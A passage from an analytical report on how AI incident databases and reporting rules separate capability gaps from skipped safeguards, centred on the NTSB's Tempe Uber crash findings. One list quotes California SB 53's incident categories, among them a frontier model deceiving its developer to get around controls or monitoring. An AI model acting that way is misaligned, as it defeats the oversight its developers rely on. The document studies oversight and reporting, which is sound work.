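Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian feature was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the speed of the test car. But Thatcham Research in the UK recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy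 or slowed significantly. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Leaving the system on required resolving the conflict between the two systems first, whereas the hospital only had to leave its dose-confirmation setting alone. Uber and Volvo resolved the conflict within nine months of the crash by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and agreeing when each system would take priority. This was engineering work rather than research, and Uber could have done it before testing at 45 mph, or added another safeguard in the meantime. It did neither, so this looks like a process failure.

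The operator was the remaining safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time. It named the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause of the crash.

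However, research on automation has consistently found that people are very poor at watching for the failures of a system that seldom fails. If Uber's only precaution had been to tell operators to concentrate, their lapses might look like a capability gap. But other precautions were available, and Uber had already used some of them:

- Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then combined their jobs so that it could run more cars.
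- Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.
- Uber knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who had broken its ban, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

After investigating a 2016 crash in Florida, the NTSB had also recommended that six makers of partly automated cars develop better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers. Uber was not building that kind of car, but the recommendation shows that the problem was publicly known. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

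Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB concluded that the division had not adequately assessed the risks of its tests, supervised its operators or guarded against complacency, and attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Safety culture is the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation manages safety.

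### Was the software's error a capability gap?

Of the failures in the Tempe crash, the misclassification most resembles a capability gap. The NTSB called identifying objects a challenging task for any automated driving system. But two design choices also caused the software to fail. It discarded an object's history and did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had good reason to allow for them, since its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers.

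Uber later changed both design choices. When it simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This suggests that the design faults were fixable with methods available at about the time of the crash. The simulation is weaker evidence that Uber had solved the classification problem in general, because Uber ran the test itself on a crash it had already studied in detail.

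The NTSB reasoned that developers should expect software under development to fail, and that the danger of each failure depends on the safeguards around it. It therefore did not need to determine how good the classifier could have been. On that view, the crash could involve both a capability gap in recognising Herzberg and several process failures in guarding against that error.

Some of the NTSB's causal findings have stronger support than others. Simulations, a track test and braking calculations support its findings on the factory braking and the inattentive operator. Nobody tested whether a second operator would have noticed Herzberg, or whether regular video reviews would have stopped this operator from using her phone, though both seem likely. The broader claim about safety culture plausibly explains why so many safeguards were missing at once, but it is hard to say exactly what would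 have happened under a better culture.

### The same crash in the AIID

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* has 25 press reports on the crash. It lists four taxonomies as applied (both versions of CSET's taxonomy, GMF and MIT) but shows classifications from only two. The CSETv1 section contains the incident number, the date and a "no" for certain kinds of intangible harm. The MIT codes are AI, unintentional, post-deployment, and "lack of capability or robustness". The table compares these codes with the causes the NTSB identified.

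| Cause in the NTSB report | Related precaution | In the displayed codes? |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not recognise Herzberg or predict her path | Keeping each object's history and allowing for jaywalkers | Only as an AI failure of capability or robustness |
| The factory emergency braking was off | Making the two systems compatible, or replacing the lost protection | No |
| The operator was watching her phone | Uber's ban on phones | No |
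| Supervisors rarely checked on operators | Reviewing videos that the cars already recorded | No |
| Only one operator was in the car | Uber's earlier practice of using two | No |
| Uber did not adequately assess the risks of testing | A safety plan and staff responsible for it | No |
| Arizona did little to oversee such tests | Expert review of applications before testing | No |
| Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk, probably impaired by drugs | Using the crosswalk 380 feet away | No |

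The entity code conflicts with the NTSB's main finding that the probable cause was a person's failure to monitor the road. Changing the code to "human" would be just as incomplete, because it would not distinguish between the operator, her supervisors and the engineers.

The timing code is also doubtful, because MIT counts a system as deployed only once end users have it. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, and at the time of the crash its own employee was testing unfinished software. On a strict reading, the crash was therefore pre-deployment, even though it happened on a public road. A pre-deployment code would at least have pointed readers to Uber's testing procedures, where the NTSB found most of the problems.

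Missing information explains only some of the gaps. Several press reports in the entry describe the operator's streaming, and one from 2019 covers the NTSB's finding that Uber had not designed the software for jaywalkers. A coder could have recorded both facts if the taxonomy had fields for them. An official investigation is most valuable for details like the removal of the second operator and the unreviewed videos.

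### Recording a safeguard that nobody used

Omissions are harder to code than actions, because a log normally contains only what happened. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to record omissions in groups of robots and AI agents that work together. In this system, every agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. The system also keeps a register of duties, such as a supervisor's duty to order a halt when a person gets too close to a robot. If nobody sends the order, the causal analysis includes its absence as a separate variable, alongside the orders that agents did send.

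The system then tests whether changing an action or omission would have prevented the harm, where possible by rerunning the incident. It grades responsibility with the formula

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where X is a minimal set of actions and omissions that would have to change to prevent the harm, and W is the set of other events that the analysis has to hold fixed for this to work. If two commands were each enough to cause an injury, both would have to change, so each has a grade of 1/2. If changing a single omission would have been enough, its grade is 1. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

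Several omissions in the Tempe crash could each have a grade of 1. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash even with the factory braking off, and the factory braking might have prevented it even with a distracted operator.

Du and Chen tested the system on CulpaBench, a benchmark they based on public records of robot accidents. The system correctly identified the responsibility they had built into the test cases. It blamed nobody for genuine accidents, while the automated judges they compared it with always blamed someone. These results show that the method can identify an omitted safeguard when the duties and the sequence of events are known, but ordinary accident records may not contain this information.

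A coder can identify an omission only if the accident record shows that a particular safeguard was required at the time and that nobody carried it out. If the record shows only that a robot arm struck a worker, the coder cannot tell whether someone should have locked the arm first. If it also shows that the site's rules required a lock during maintenance and that the lock was still in its cabinet, the omission is clear. The coder still has to judge whether the lock would have held the arm, which is why Du and Chen report a breach of duty separately from its causal effect.

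The result also depends on which duties are registered, because Du and Chen's system finds an agent culpable only if it broke a registered duty. Uber had a written rule against phone use but no formal safety plan, so a register based on its own policies would show the operator's breach but might show none by the managers who removed the second operator. Companies with the fewest written rules could then appear to have the fewest process failures. The NTSB avoided this problem by comparing Uber with general standards of safety management that the company had not adopted. Du and Chen also acknowledge that their analysis can't detect influence outside the recorded messages, which probably wouldn't include a staffing decision made five months before the crash.

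### Triggers and deadlines for mandatory reports

The NTSB investigates individual accidents in depth. Mandatory reporting could collect facts about many more incidents, though in much less detail. As of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). China's rules concern illegal content. Some industries also have their own reporting rules, such as the US rules on crashes of automated vehicles.

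Sidhu and colleagues set out the triggers and deadlines in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act and in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models:

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
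| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
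3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York has adopted the same definition, which is much narrower than the EU's. Neither the Tempe crash nor the hospital overdose would meet it.

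As of December 2026, Article 73 of the AI Act has little practical effect. It applies to high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for those systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. Few companies are likely to file reports under Article 73 before then. Du and Chen write that the Act's requirement for high-risk systems to record events is already in force, but the amendment postponed that duty too. It did not postpone the Act's separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models.

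### Would the reports include skipped precautions?

None of these triggers depends on whether someone skipped a precaution. The EU's definition depends on the harm and requires only that an AI system led to it "directly or indirectly". California's definition specifies more about how the incident happened, but it can still cover both capability gaps and process failures. If thieves stole a model's weights and someone died as a result, the developer would have to report it whether the thieves had used an unknown flaw or one the developer had left unpatched for a year.

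California's fourth category comes closest to covering precautions, because it applies only if the developer had controls or monitoring for the model to get around. A report on such an incident would probably describe the control that failed. To separate a capability gap from a process failure, the report would also have to state whether a better control was available.

For this purpose, a report's contents matter more than its trigger. The OECD intends its proposed framework for incident reports as a global benchmark. The framework includes a question about direct causes and contributing factors, but for the Tempe crash the answer would cover only the software's role, not the disabled braking or the unwatched videos. CSET's 2025 proposal for mandatory reporting, by Dixon and Frase, has five standard components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the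 people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. A company could mention a disabled safeguard under technical data or context, but no component is specifically about precautions. An honest company could therefore complete all five without mentioning the disabled safeguard, which is the fact a coder most needs.

A form would produce better evidence if it included a direct question, such as which safeguards could have prevented the harm, which were installed, and which were off at the time. Uber could have answered much of this within Article 73's ten-day limit for deaths, because it already knew that the factory braking was off and that only one operator was in the car. The organisational causes would take longer to establish. Uber's internal and external reviews of its safety procedures were not complete until it resumed testing nine months later, so a follow-up report would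 also be needed.

Rules that cover near misses, as CSET's proposal does, could also provide evidence of process failures before anyone is hurt. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Nobody was harmed, so a rule like Article 73 would not have required a report. A near-miss rule would have led to a report only if someone at Uber had watched the video.

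### Honest answers and public access

Companies have a reason not to admit that they skipped a known precaution, since the admission could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. Penalties may encourage companies to take precautions, but they can also discourage candid reports.

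Aviation deals with this partly by keeping some reporting away from the regulator. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary system that guarantees anonymity and offers some protection from liability. The NTSB also has no regulatory power. It does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. Wei and Heim say companies are more willing to cooperate with the NTSB because it lacks regulatory power, is independent of politics and is open to outside parties. Uber gave investigators comprehensive data on the fatal trip. Investigators still need to check what they are told, since the operator's account conflicted with the tablet's records.

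Reporting to a government is also different from publishing. The NTSB makes its reports public, so anyone can compare its findings on Tempe with the AIID's codes. Wei and Heim treat what happens after a report arrives as a separate choice, with options that include sharing the information, disclosing it, auditing the company and taking regulatory action. If a regulator kept reports confidential, people who code incidents from public sources couldn't use them, even though the regulator might learn a lot about skipped precautions.

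The NTSB also recommended collecting information before accidents happen. It asked the US road-safety regulator to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated driving systems on public roads, and to check whether each company's plans include appropriate safeguards, such as monitoring operators. These assessments were voluntary at the time, and Uber submitted its first one more than seven months after Herzberg's death. An assessment written before the crash would have shown which precautions Uber knew about, without the risk of hindsight bias.

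## Whether the codings separate capability gaps from process failures

The last three columns of the table compare the main schemes on the three facts a coder needs to tell a capability gap from a process failure. The table also includes the NTSB's Tempe investigation for comparison, although it is not a coding scheme.

| Scheme | Data source | What the causal field records | What failed? | Was a remedy available? | Did anyone apply it? |
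|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | AIID | Specification, robustness or assurance fault | Yes | No | No |
| CSET's six mechanisms | AIID | Pathway from deployment to harm | Broadly | No | No |
| GMF | AIID, with expert inference | Probable technical fault | Yes, often as a guess | No | No |
| MIT causal codes | AIID, read by a language model | Entity, intent and timing | Barely | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | AIID and AIAAIC | 14 failure modes | Yes | No | Only for users who did not review output |
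| Hadan and colleagues | AIAAIC | Organisational, human and technical causes | Partly | Sometimes implied, as by a legal duty | Sometimes |
| Agent Incident Registry | Public sources with quotations | The agent's role and what happened to any guardrail | Yes | No | For about a fifth of records |
| Paul and Nandy | Post-mortems and issue trackers | 23 failure modes | Yes | No, though they tested some remedies separately | No |
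| Wu | One operator's post-mortems | Trigger, amplifier and concealer | Yes | No | Partly, for missing detection |
| NTSB on Tempe | Official investigation | Probable cause and contributing factors, in prose | Yes | Usually | Yes |

Most of the schemes record what failed, but none has a field for whether a remedy was available. Sidhu and colleagues argue that one database can usefully host several taxonomies because they address different aspects of an incident. That is a good reason to keep GMF alongside CSET's harm taxonomy, but using both still wouldn't show whether a remedy was available.

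### Three incidents under the main schemes

The next table applies the schemes to the English-test case, the Colorado court motion and the Tempe crash. "Published" means the scheme's own coders assigned the code. The other codes are illustrative applications of the schemes' definitions, and another coder might choose differently.

| Scheme | English test | Colorado motion | Tempe crash |
|---|---|---|---|
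| CSET's mechanisms | Failure of human oversight (published) | AI failure and failure of human oversight | AI failure and failure of human oversight |
| GMF | Potential generalization failure | Known misinformation generation hazard | Potential generalization failure |
| MIT causal codes | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | AI, unintentional, post-deployment (published) |
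| Li and colleagues | Outside the study's scope | Hallucination and improper use (published) | Outside the study's scope |
| Test of the three facts | Software's errors: undetermined. No pilot and late expert review: process failures | Invented cases: capability gap. Unread citations: process failure | Recognising pedestrians in general: undetermined. No working backup brake and little supervision: process failures |

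Some cells list two mechanisms because, as Hoffmann notes, poor model performance and failed oversight can occur together. All three incidents have the same MIT codes, although a coder could defend coding the Colorado motion as "human" because a lawyer filed it.

One way to test a code is to imagine different precautions and see whether the code changes. If ETS had run a proper pilot and found a very low error rate, one process failure would disappear, but "failure of human oversight" could still apply because it depends on reviewers accepting bad flags. If Uber had kept two operators in the car and reviewed their videos, and both operators had still failed to notice Herzberg, the MIT codes would not change.

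The code for the Colorado motion, "improper use", would no longer fit if the lawyer had looked up every case and a faulty legal database had confirmed them. It is the only published code in the table that clearly depends on whether someone took a precaution.

### Facts that nobody can recover

Paeth and colleagues argue that uncertainty about incidents is unavoidable. Even a developer may not know how a system was set up, for example if a customer connected the model to other software or supplied its own data. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave some information missing. If they are right, no database could apply the three-fact test to every incident.

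They reply that aviation and cybersecurity face similar uncertainty and still run incident reporting systems. They recommend recording how certain each label is, as GMF does. Some of the three facts are also easier to find than others. Perhaps only the hospital knows whether it had turned off dose confirmation, but anyone with the vendor's manual can check whether the setting existed. Coders can often use manuals, technical standards and research papers to establish whether a remedy was available, without the organisation's cooperation. This works less well for systems that an organisation built for itself and never documented publicly.

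Some incidents also have no single date for which a coder can judge what was available. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process. A coder could divide such a case into periods. An error that nobody could have detected in the first year might be a process failure two years later, if an ordinary audit would have found it by then.

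### Joint causes and hindsight

Many incidents involve both a capability gap and a process failure, so the best way to compare how common the two causes are is to count each one separately. Suppose that 30 of 100 incidents involve only process failures, 20 involve only capability gaps and 50 involve both. Process failures then occur in 80 per cent of incidents and capability gaps in 70 per cent. The researcher should also report the 50 per cent overlap so that these figures do not mislead readers.

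These counts still depend on how thoroughly each incident was investigated. A twenty-month federal investigation will reveal more skipped precautions than a newspaper article, so an incident with a long report will tend to look more like a process failure. Researchers should therefore compare only incidents with similar evidence, or report results separately for each type of source.

Hindsight is harder to deal with. Once a coder knows that a car hit a pedestrian, almost any missing safeguard looks like an obvious omission. One remedy is to require that a document from before the incident, such as a manual or a standard, names the precaution. Another is to give coders a description of the system and its safeguards, and have them judge which safeguards were missing before they learn whether anything went wrong. The descriptions would include some deployments that caused no harm.

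Coders who require an earlier document will undercount process failures in fields where nobody has written the standards yet. They would miss a company that skipped an elementary check if no document mentioned it. This bias is predictable, and coders can reduce it by also accepting evidence that similar organisations already used the precaution.

### Deployments that skipped the precaution without harm

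Incident databases omit organisations that skipped a precaution and had no incident, so they cannot show whether skipping it is associated with incidents. Suppose coders find that 40 of 50 hospitals with transcription incidents had skipped a noise test. The database would contain the same 40 process failures whether 80 or 20 of every 100 hospitals without an incident had also skipped it. Skipping the test would be equally common in both groups if the figure were 80, but if it were 20, the odds of having skipped it would be 16 times as high among the hospitals with incidents.

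This objection rules out using such counts alone to estimate how much harm a precaution prevents. It is weaker against classifying a single case, because an investigator can find that a particular hospital skipped an available test, and that the test would have exposed the fault, without knowing what other hospitals did. To estimate the general effect, researchers could survey a sample of similar hospitals instead of all of them.

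Mengesha and colleagues use their monitoring framework to address a related problem. An analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. For automated vehicles in the US, recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the estimated distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per mile fell by roughly 40 per cent.

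Mengesha and colleagues could not use the framework to classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, partly because attackers do not report failed attempts. Even the vehicle figures do not show which safeguards work, because the mileage is a total for all cars. Comparing cars with and without a particular safeguard would require the mileage and number of crashes for each group.

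### What missing information does to the 89 AI failures

The effect of missing information is easy to calculate for the 89 AI failures in Hoffmann's sample. Nobody has coded them for precautions, so the numbers that follow are only illustrative. Suppose coders had enough evidence to decide whether 30 of the incidents involved a process failure, and found that 20 did. The other 59 would remain undetermined.

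The true share of incidents involving a process failure could be anywhere from 22 per cent (20/89), if none of the 59 undecided incidents involved one, to 89 per cent (79/89), if all of them did. The share among the 30 decided incidents, 67 per cent (20/30), is correct for the whole set only if process failures are equally common among the undecided ones. That seems unlikely, because much of the evidence comes from lawsuits and audits, and people sue when they suspect that somebody was at fault.

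This range is 66 percentage points wide, equal to the share of incidents left undecided (59 of 89). To narrow it to 20 points, coders would need to decide at least 72 of the 89 incidents. Adding incidents with equally poor evidence would not narrow it.

Researchers can narrow the range by making assumptions, provided they state them. If they assumed that 30 to 80 per cent of the undecided incidents involved a process failure, the overall share would be 42 to 76 per cent. Most of the precision would come from their judgement rather than the incident records.

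Coding a cause as absent because a report doesn't mention it is a less visible assumption. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, a study of Korean investigation reports, does this, coding a cause as present only if the report explicitly identifies it. This may be reasonable when official investigators routinely look for such causes. If the 89 AI failures were coded the same way, the estimate would be 22 per cent, the lowest possible figure.

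### Correcting for coding errors

Even with complete information, coders make mistakes. If researchers know how often, they can correct the result with this formula:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here p is the true share of incidents with a process failure, and q is the share that coders label as having one. Sensitivity, Se, is the proportion of incidents with a process failure that coders recognise. Specificity, Sp, is the proportion of other incidents that they correctly label as not having one. The share q is the sum of correct positive labels, Se × p, and false ones, (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). Solving for p gives the formula.

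Suppose coders label 60 per cent of incidents as process failures, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. The true share is (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 40 per cent. In 100 incidents, the coders would correctly label 36 of the 40 process failures but also mislabel 24 of the other 60, so coding errors would produce the apparent majority of process failures.

A low specificity is plausible for this distinction, because hindsight leads coders to think precautions were skipped when they weren't. The estimated true share would be 57 per cent with a specificity of 0.8 but only 25 per cent with 0.5. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

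To measure these error rates, researchers need a set of incidents whose causes they already know, perhaps from official investigations. None of the studies compared above reports such rates for capability gaps and process failures. Lambros and Wilson (2026) made a similar correction in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into categories of security risk, and a human reviewer checked 1,200. The share of correct labels ranged from 93 per cent for some categories to 13 per cent for one that the models confused with its neighbours. After correcting for these errors, Lambros and Wilson found that many categories could plausibly occupy ten or more different positions in the ranking.

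Two of the difficulties Lambros and Wilson had would also affect the coding of precautions. All 323 of their direct checks of label accuracy used software security records, so they had no measured error rate for incidents from AIAAIC. Error rates measured on NTSB reports might likewise not apply to press stories. One classifier they tested also never used the label "out of scope", although about 38 per cent of the human-checked incidents belonged there. They point out that a correction cannot recover a category that the classifier never uses. If a model always assigned either "capability gap" or "process failure", a correction could not recover "undetermined" either.

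### Can language models do the coding?

Language models could code thousands of incidents, and there is some evidence that they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Mengesha and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge whether incidents matched two monitoring questions, one on injuries involving automated vehicles and one on chatbots. Three people rated a sample of incidents for the vehicle question, and four people did so for the chatbot question. The table gives the average kappas.

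| Question | Judgement | Model and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Right subject | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| | Right harmful event | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| | Both | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots | Right subject | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| | Right harmful event | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| | Both | 0.81 | 0.68 |

On the combined judgement, the model agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with each other. The combined figure does not show that the model did much worse at recognising the harmful event in vehicle incidents. Mengesha and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check because it covers one run of one model and only a few pairs of raters. One pair agreed perfectly on the chatbot question, and the researchers suspect this was because the rater had seen the model's labels.

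The test also concerned who was at risk and what happened to them, which incident records usually contain, unlike precautions. By default, the model saw only an incident's title, short description and the names of the parties. For Tempe, such a summary might not mention that Uber had removed the second operator. A model and four people reading it could then all agree that there was no evidence of a staffing failure, even though there was one.

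Coders cannot identify a cause that the incident description omits, however well they read. Suppose 100 incidents have identical descriptions, and 60 of them involved a skipped test that the descriptions do not mention. A coder who relies only on the text must treat all 100 alike. The most accurate option is to label them all process failures, which is wrong for 40 of them. Coders who all did this would agree perfectly despite those 40 errors.

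A language model may supply facts missing from the record, such as which safeguards transcription tools offered in 2022. These could help a coder establish whether a remedy was available, but the model may also include safeguards that appeared after the incident, so the coder should ask for a dated source and check it. The coder can't learn from the model whether a particular hospital had switched a safeguard off unless someone has published that fact.

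Mengesha and colleagues' tool instructs the model to answer "indeterminate" instead of "false" when in doubt, a rule worth copying. For precautions, coders should also choose "indeterminate" over "true" when in doubt, so that they don't assume by default that a process failure was present or absent.

### How reliably people code organisational causes

Other industries have coded organisational causes for longer. The best-known scheme is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which is widely used by aviation researchers. It has 19 categories at four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. A coder could place the Tempe operator's phone use under unsafe acts and the failure to review the videos under unsafe supervision.

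The evidence on the reliability of HFACS is mixed. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) found it reliable both between people and over time. After a two-day course, 125 safety professionals classified 95 causes from real industrial accidents, then did so again two weeks later. However, they received causes already extracted from the accident reports, exactly five for each category, so they did not have to find the causes themselves.

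*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested HFACS in military air traffic control and found low agreement on categories among both controllers and human factors specialists. The US Department of Defense uses a more detailed version with about 150 subcategories, called nanocodes. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips had 22 military officers apply this version to an interview about one aviation incident (*Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*). O'Connor and Walker (2011) used a more realistic setting, dividing 204 trainee safety officers into 30 simulated investigation boards (*Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*).

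A review by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell listed both of these studies as finding HFACS reliable. Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter that the coders' overall agreement was acceptable only because they agreed on which nanocodes clearly did not apply, and that their agreement on the actual causes was not acceptable. For example, if two coders each choose five of 147 nanocodes and have none in common, they still agree on the 137 that neither chose, which is 93 per cent of the total. Burnham added that the Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the detailed version was unreliable.

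Shappell has replied in print that the nanocodes are not part of HFACS itself, and that the department should have reduced their number instead of abandoning the system. Shappell also blames some poor results on untrained coders and on studies that asked people to identify causes before classifying them. Shappell co-wrote both the review and the favourable 2016 study, and so has an interest in the question. The point about nanocodes is reasonable, but the point about identifying causes is less reassuring for AI incidents, because someone has to identify the causes before anyone can classify them, and press reports rarely list them.

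Medical studies suggest that people can code human lapses consistently when the categories are few and well defined. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* tested a tool for finding non-technical errors, such as poor communication, in 430 surgical deaths. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 for the four individual types of error, but was 0.69 for all four together. The test of the three facts would have the same problem, because two coders with an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each fact would agree on all three only 73 per cent of the time.

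Coders also agree less as categories become more specific. In *Getting the whole story*, a study of patient complaints and staff reports about unsafe care, two coders agreed more on the broad area of a patient's complaint (0.69) than on the specific problem (0.55), using a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. A scheme for AI incidents should therefore begin with a few broad questions about precautions rather than 150 types of organisational failure.

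Good coding takes a lot of work even with better sources. *A novel framework for human factors analysis and classification system* adapts HFACS to medical errors. Two trained experts independently coded 180 root-cause reports and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus, and a third expert then reviewed the results. An AI incident database could follow this procedure for its best-documented incidents, but few of its records come with a root-cause report.

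None of these studies tests whether coders can recognise a capability gap. HFACS classifies human and organisational failures, so a high kappa would show that coders agree on the type of failure, not on whether any known precaution could have prevented the accident.

### Fields that would make the distinction codable

Some proposed reporting forms come close to separating capability gaps from process failures. The European Commission's draft form asks what went wrong with the system and what the likely cause is. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template with a text box for known limitations, safeguards and mitigations, and a list of suspected factors that includes organisational context and governance gaps. Reporters can add to their answers in follow-up reports. But the form does not ask separately whether a safeguard was available and whether it was working, so "the tool had a confirmation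 setting" would be a complete answer even if a hospital had switched it off.

A database could record the missing facts in eight fields, filled in once for each contributing factor and each precaution. The table uses Uber's removal of the second operator as an example.

| Field | Entry for the Tempe crash |
|---|---|
| What failed | The operator did not watch the road |
| Precaution that might have prevented the harm | A second person in the car |
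| Dated evidence that it was available | Uber used two people per car until autumn 2017 |
| State at the time: working, badly applied, switched off, never adopted or unknown | Withdrawn about five months earlier, so "switched off" |
| How reliably it works, and how anyone knows | Probably helpful, but nobody tested it |
| Who could have applied it | Uber's self-driving division |
| Source and certainty of each entry | NTSB report; known, except for reliability |
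| Whether similar deployments used it | Unknown |

Coders would derive "capability gap" or "process failure" from the entries, using a published threshold for reliability, instead of choosing between them directly. They would code an incident as "capability gap" only if a documented search had found no sufficiently reliable precaution, and as "undetermined" if an unknown entry could change the result. Under a strict threshold, the second operator would remain undetermined until someone measured how often a second person catches what the first one misses.

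Separate fields would also let researchers measure how often coders agree on each fact. Someone who disagreed with the reliability threshold could change it and recalculate every code without rereading the incidents.
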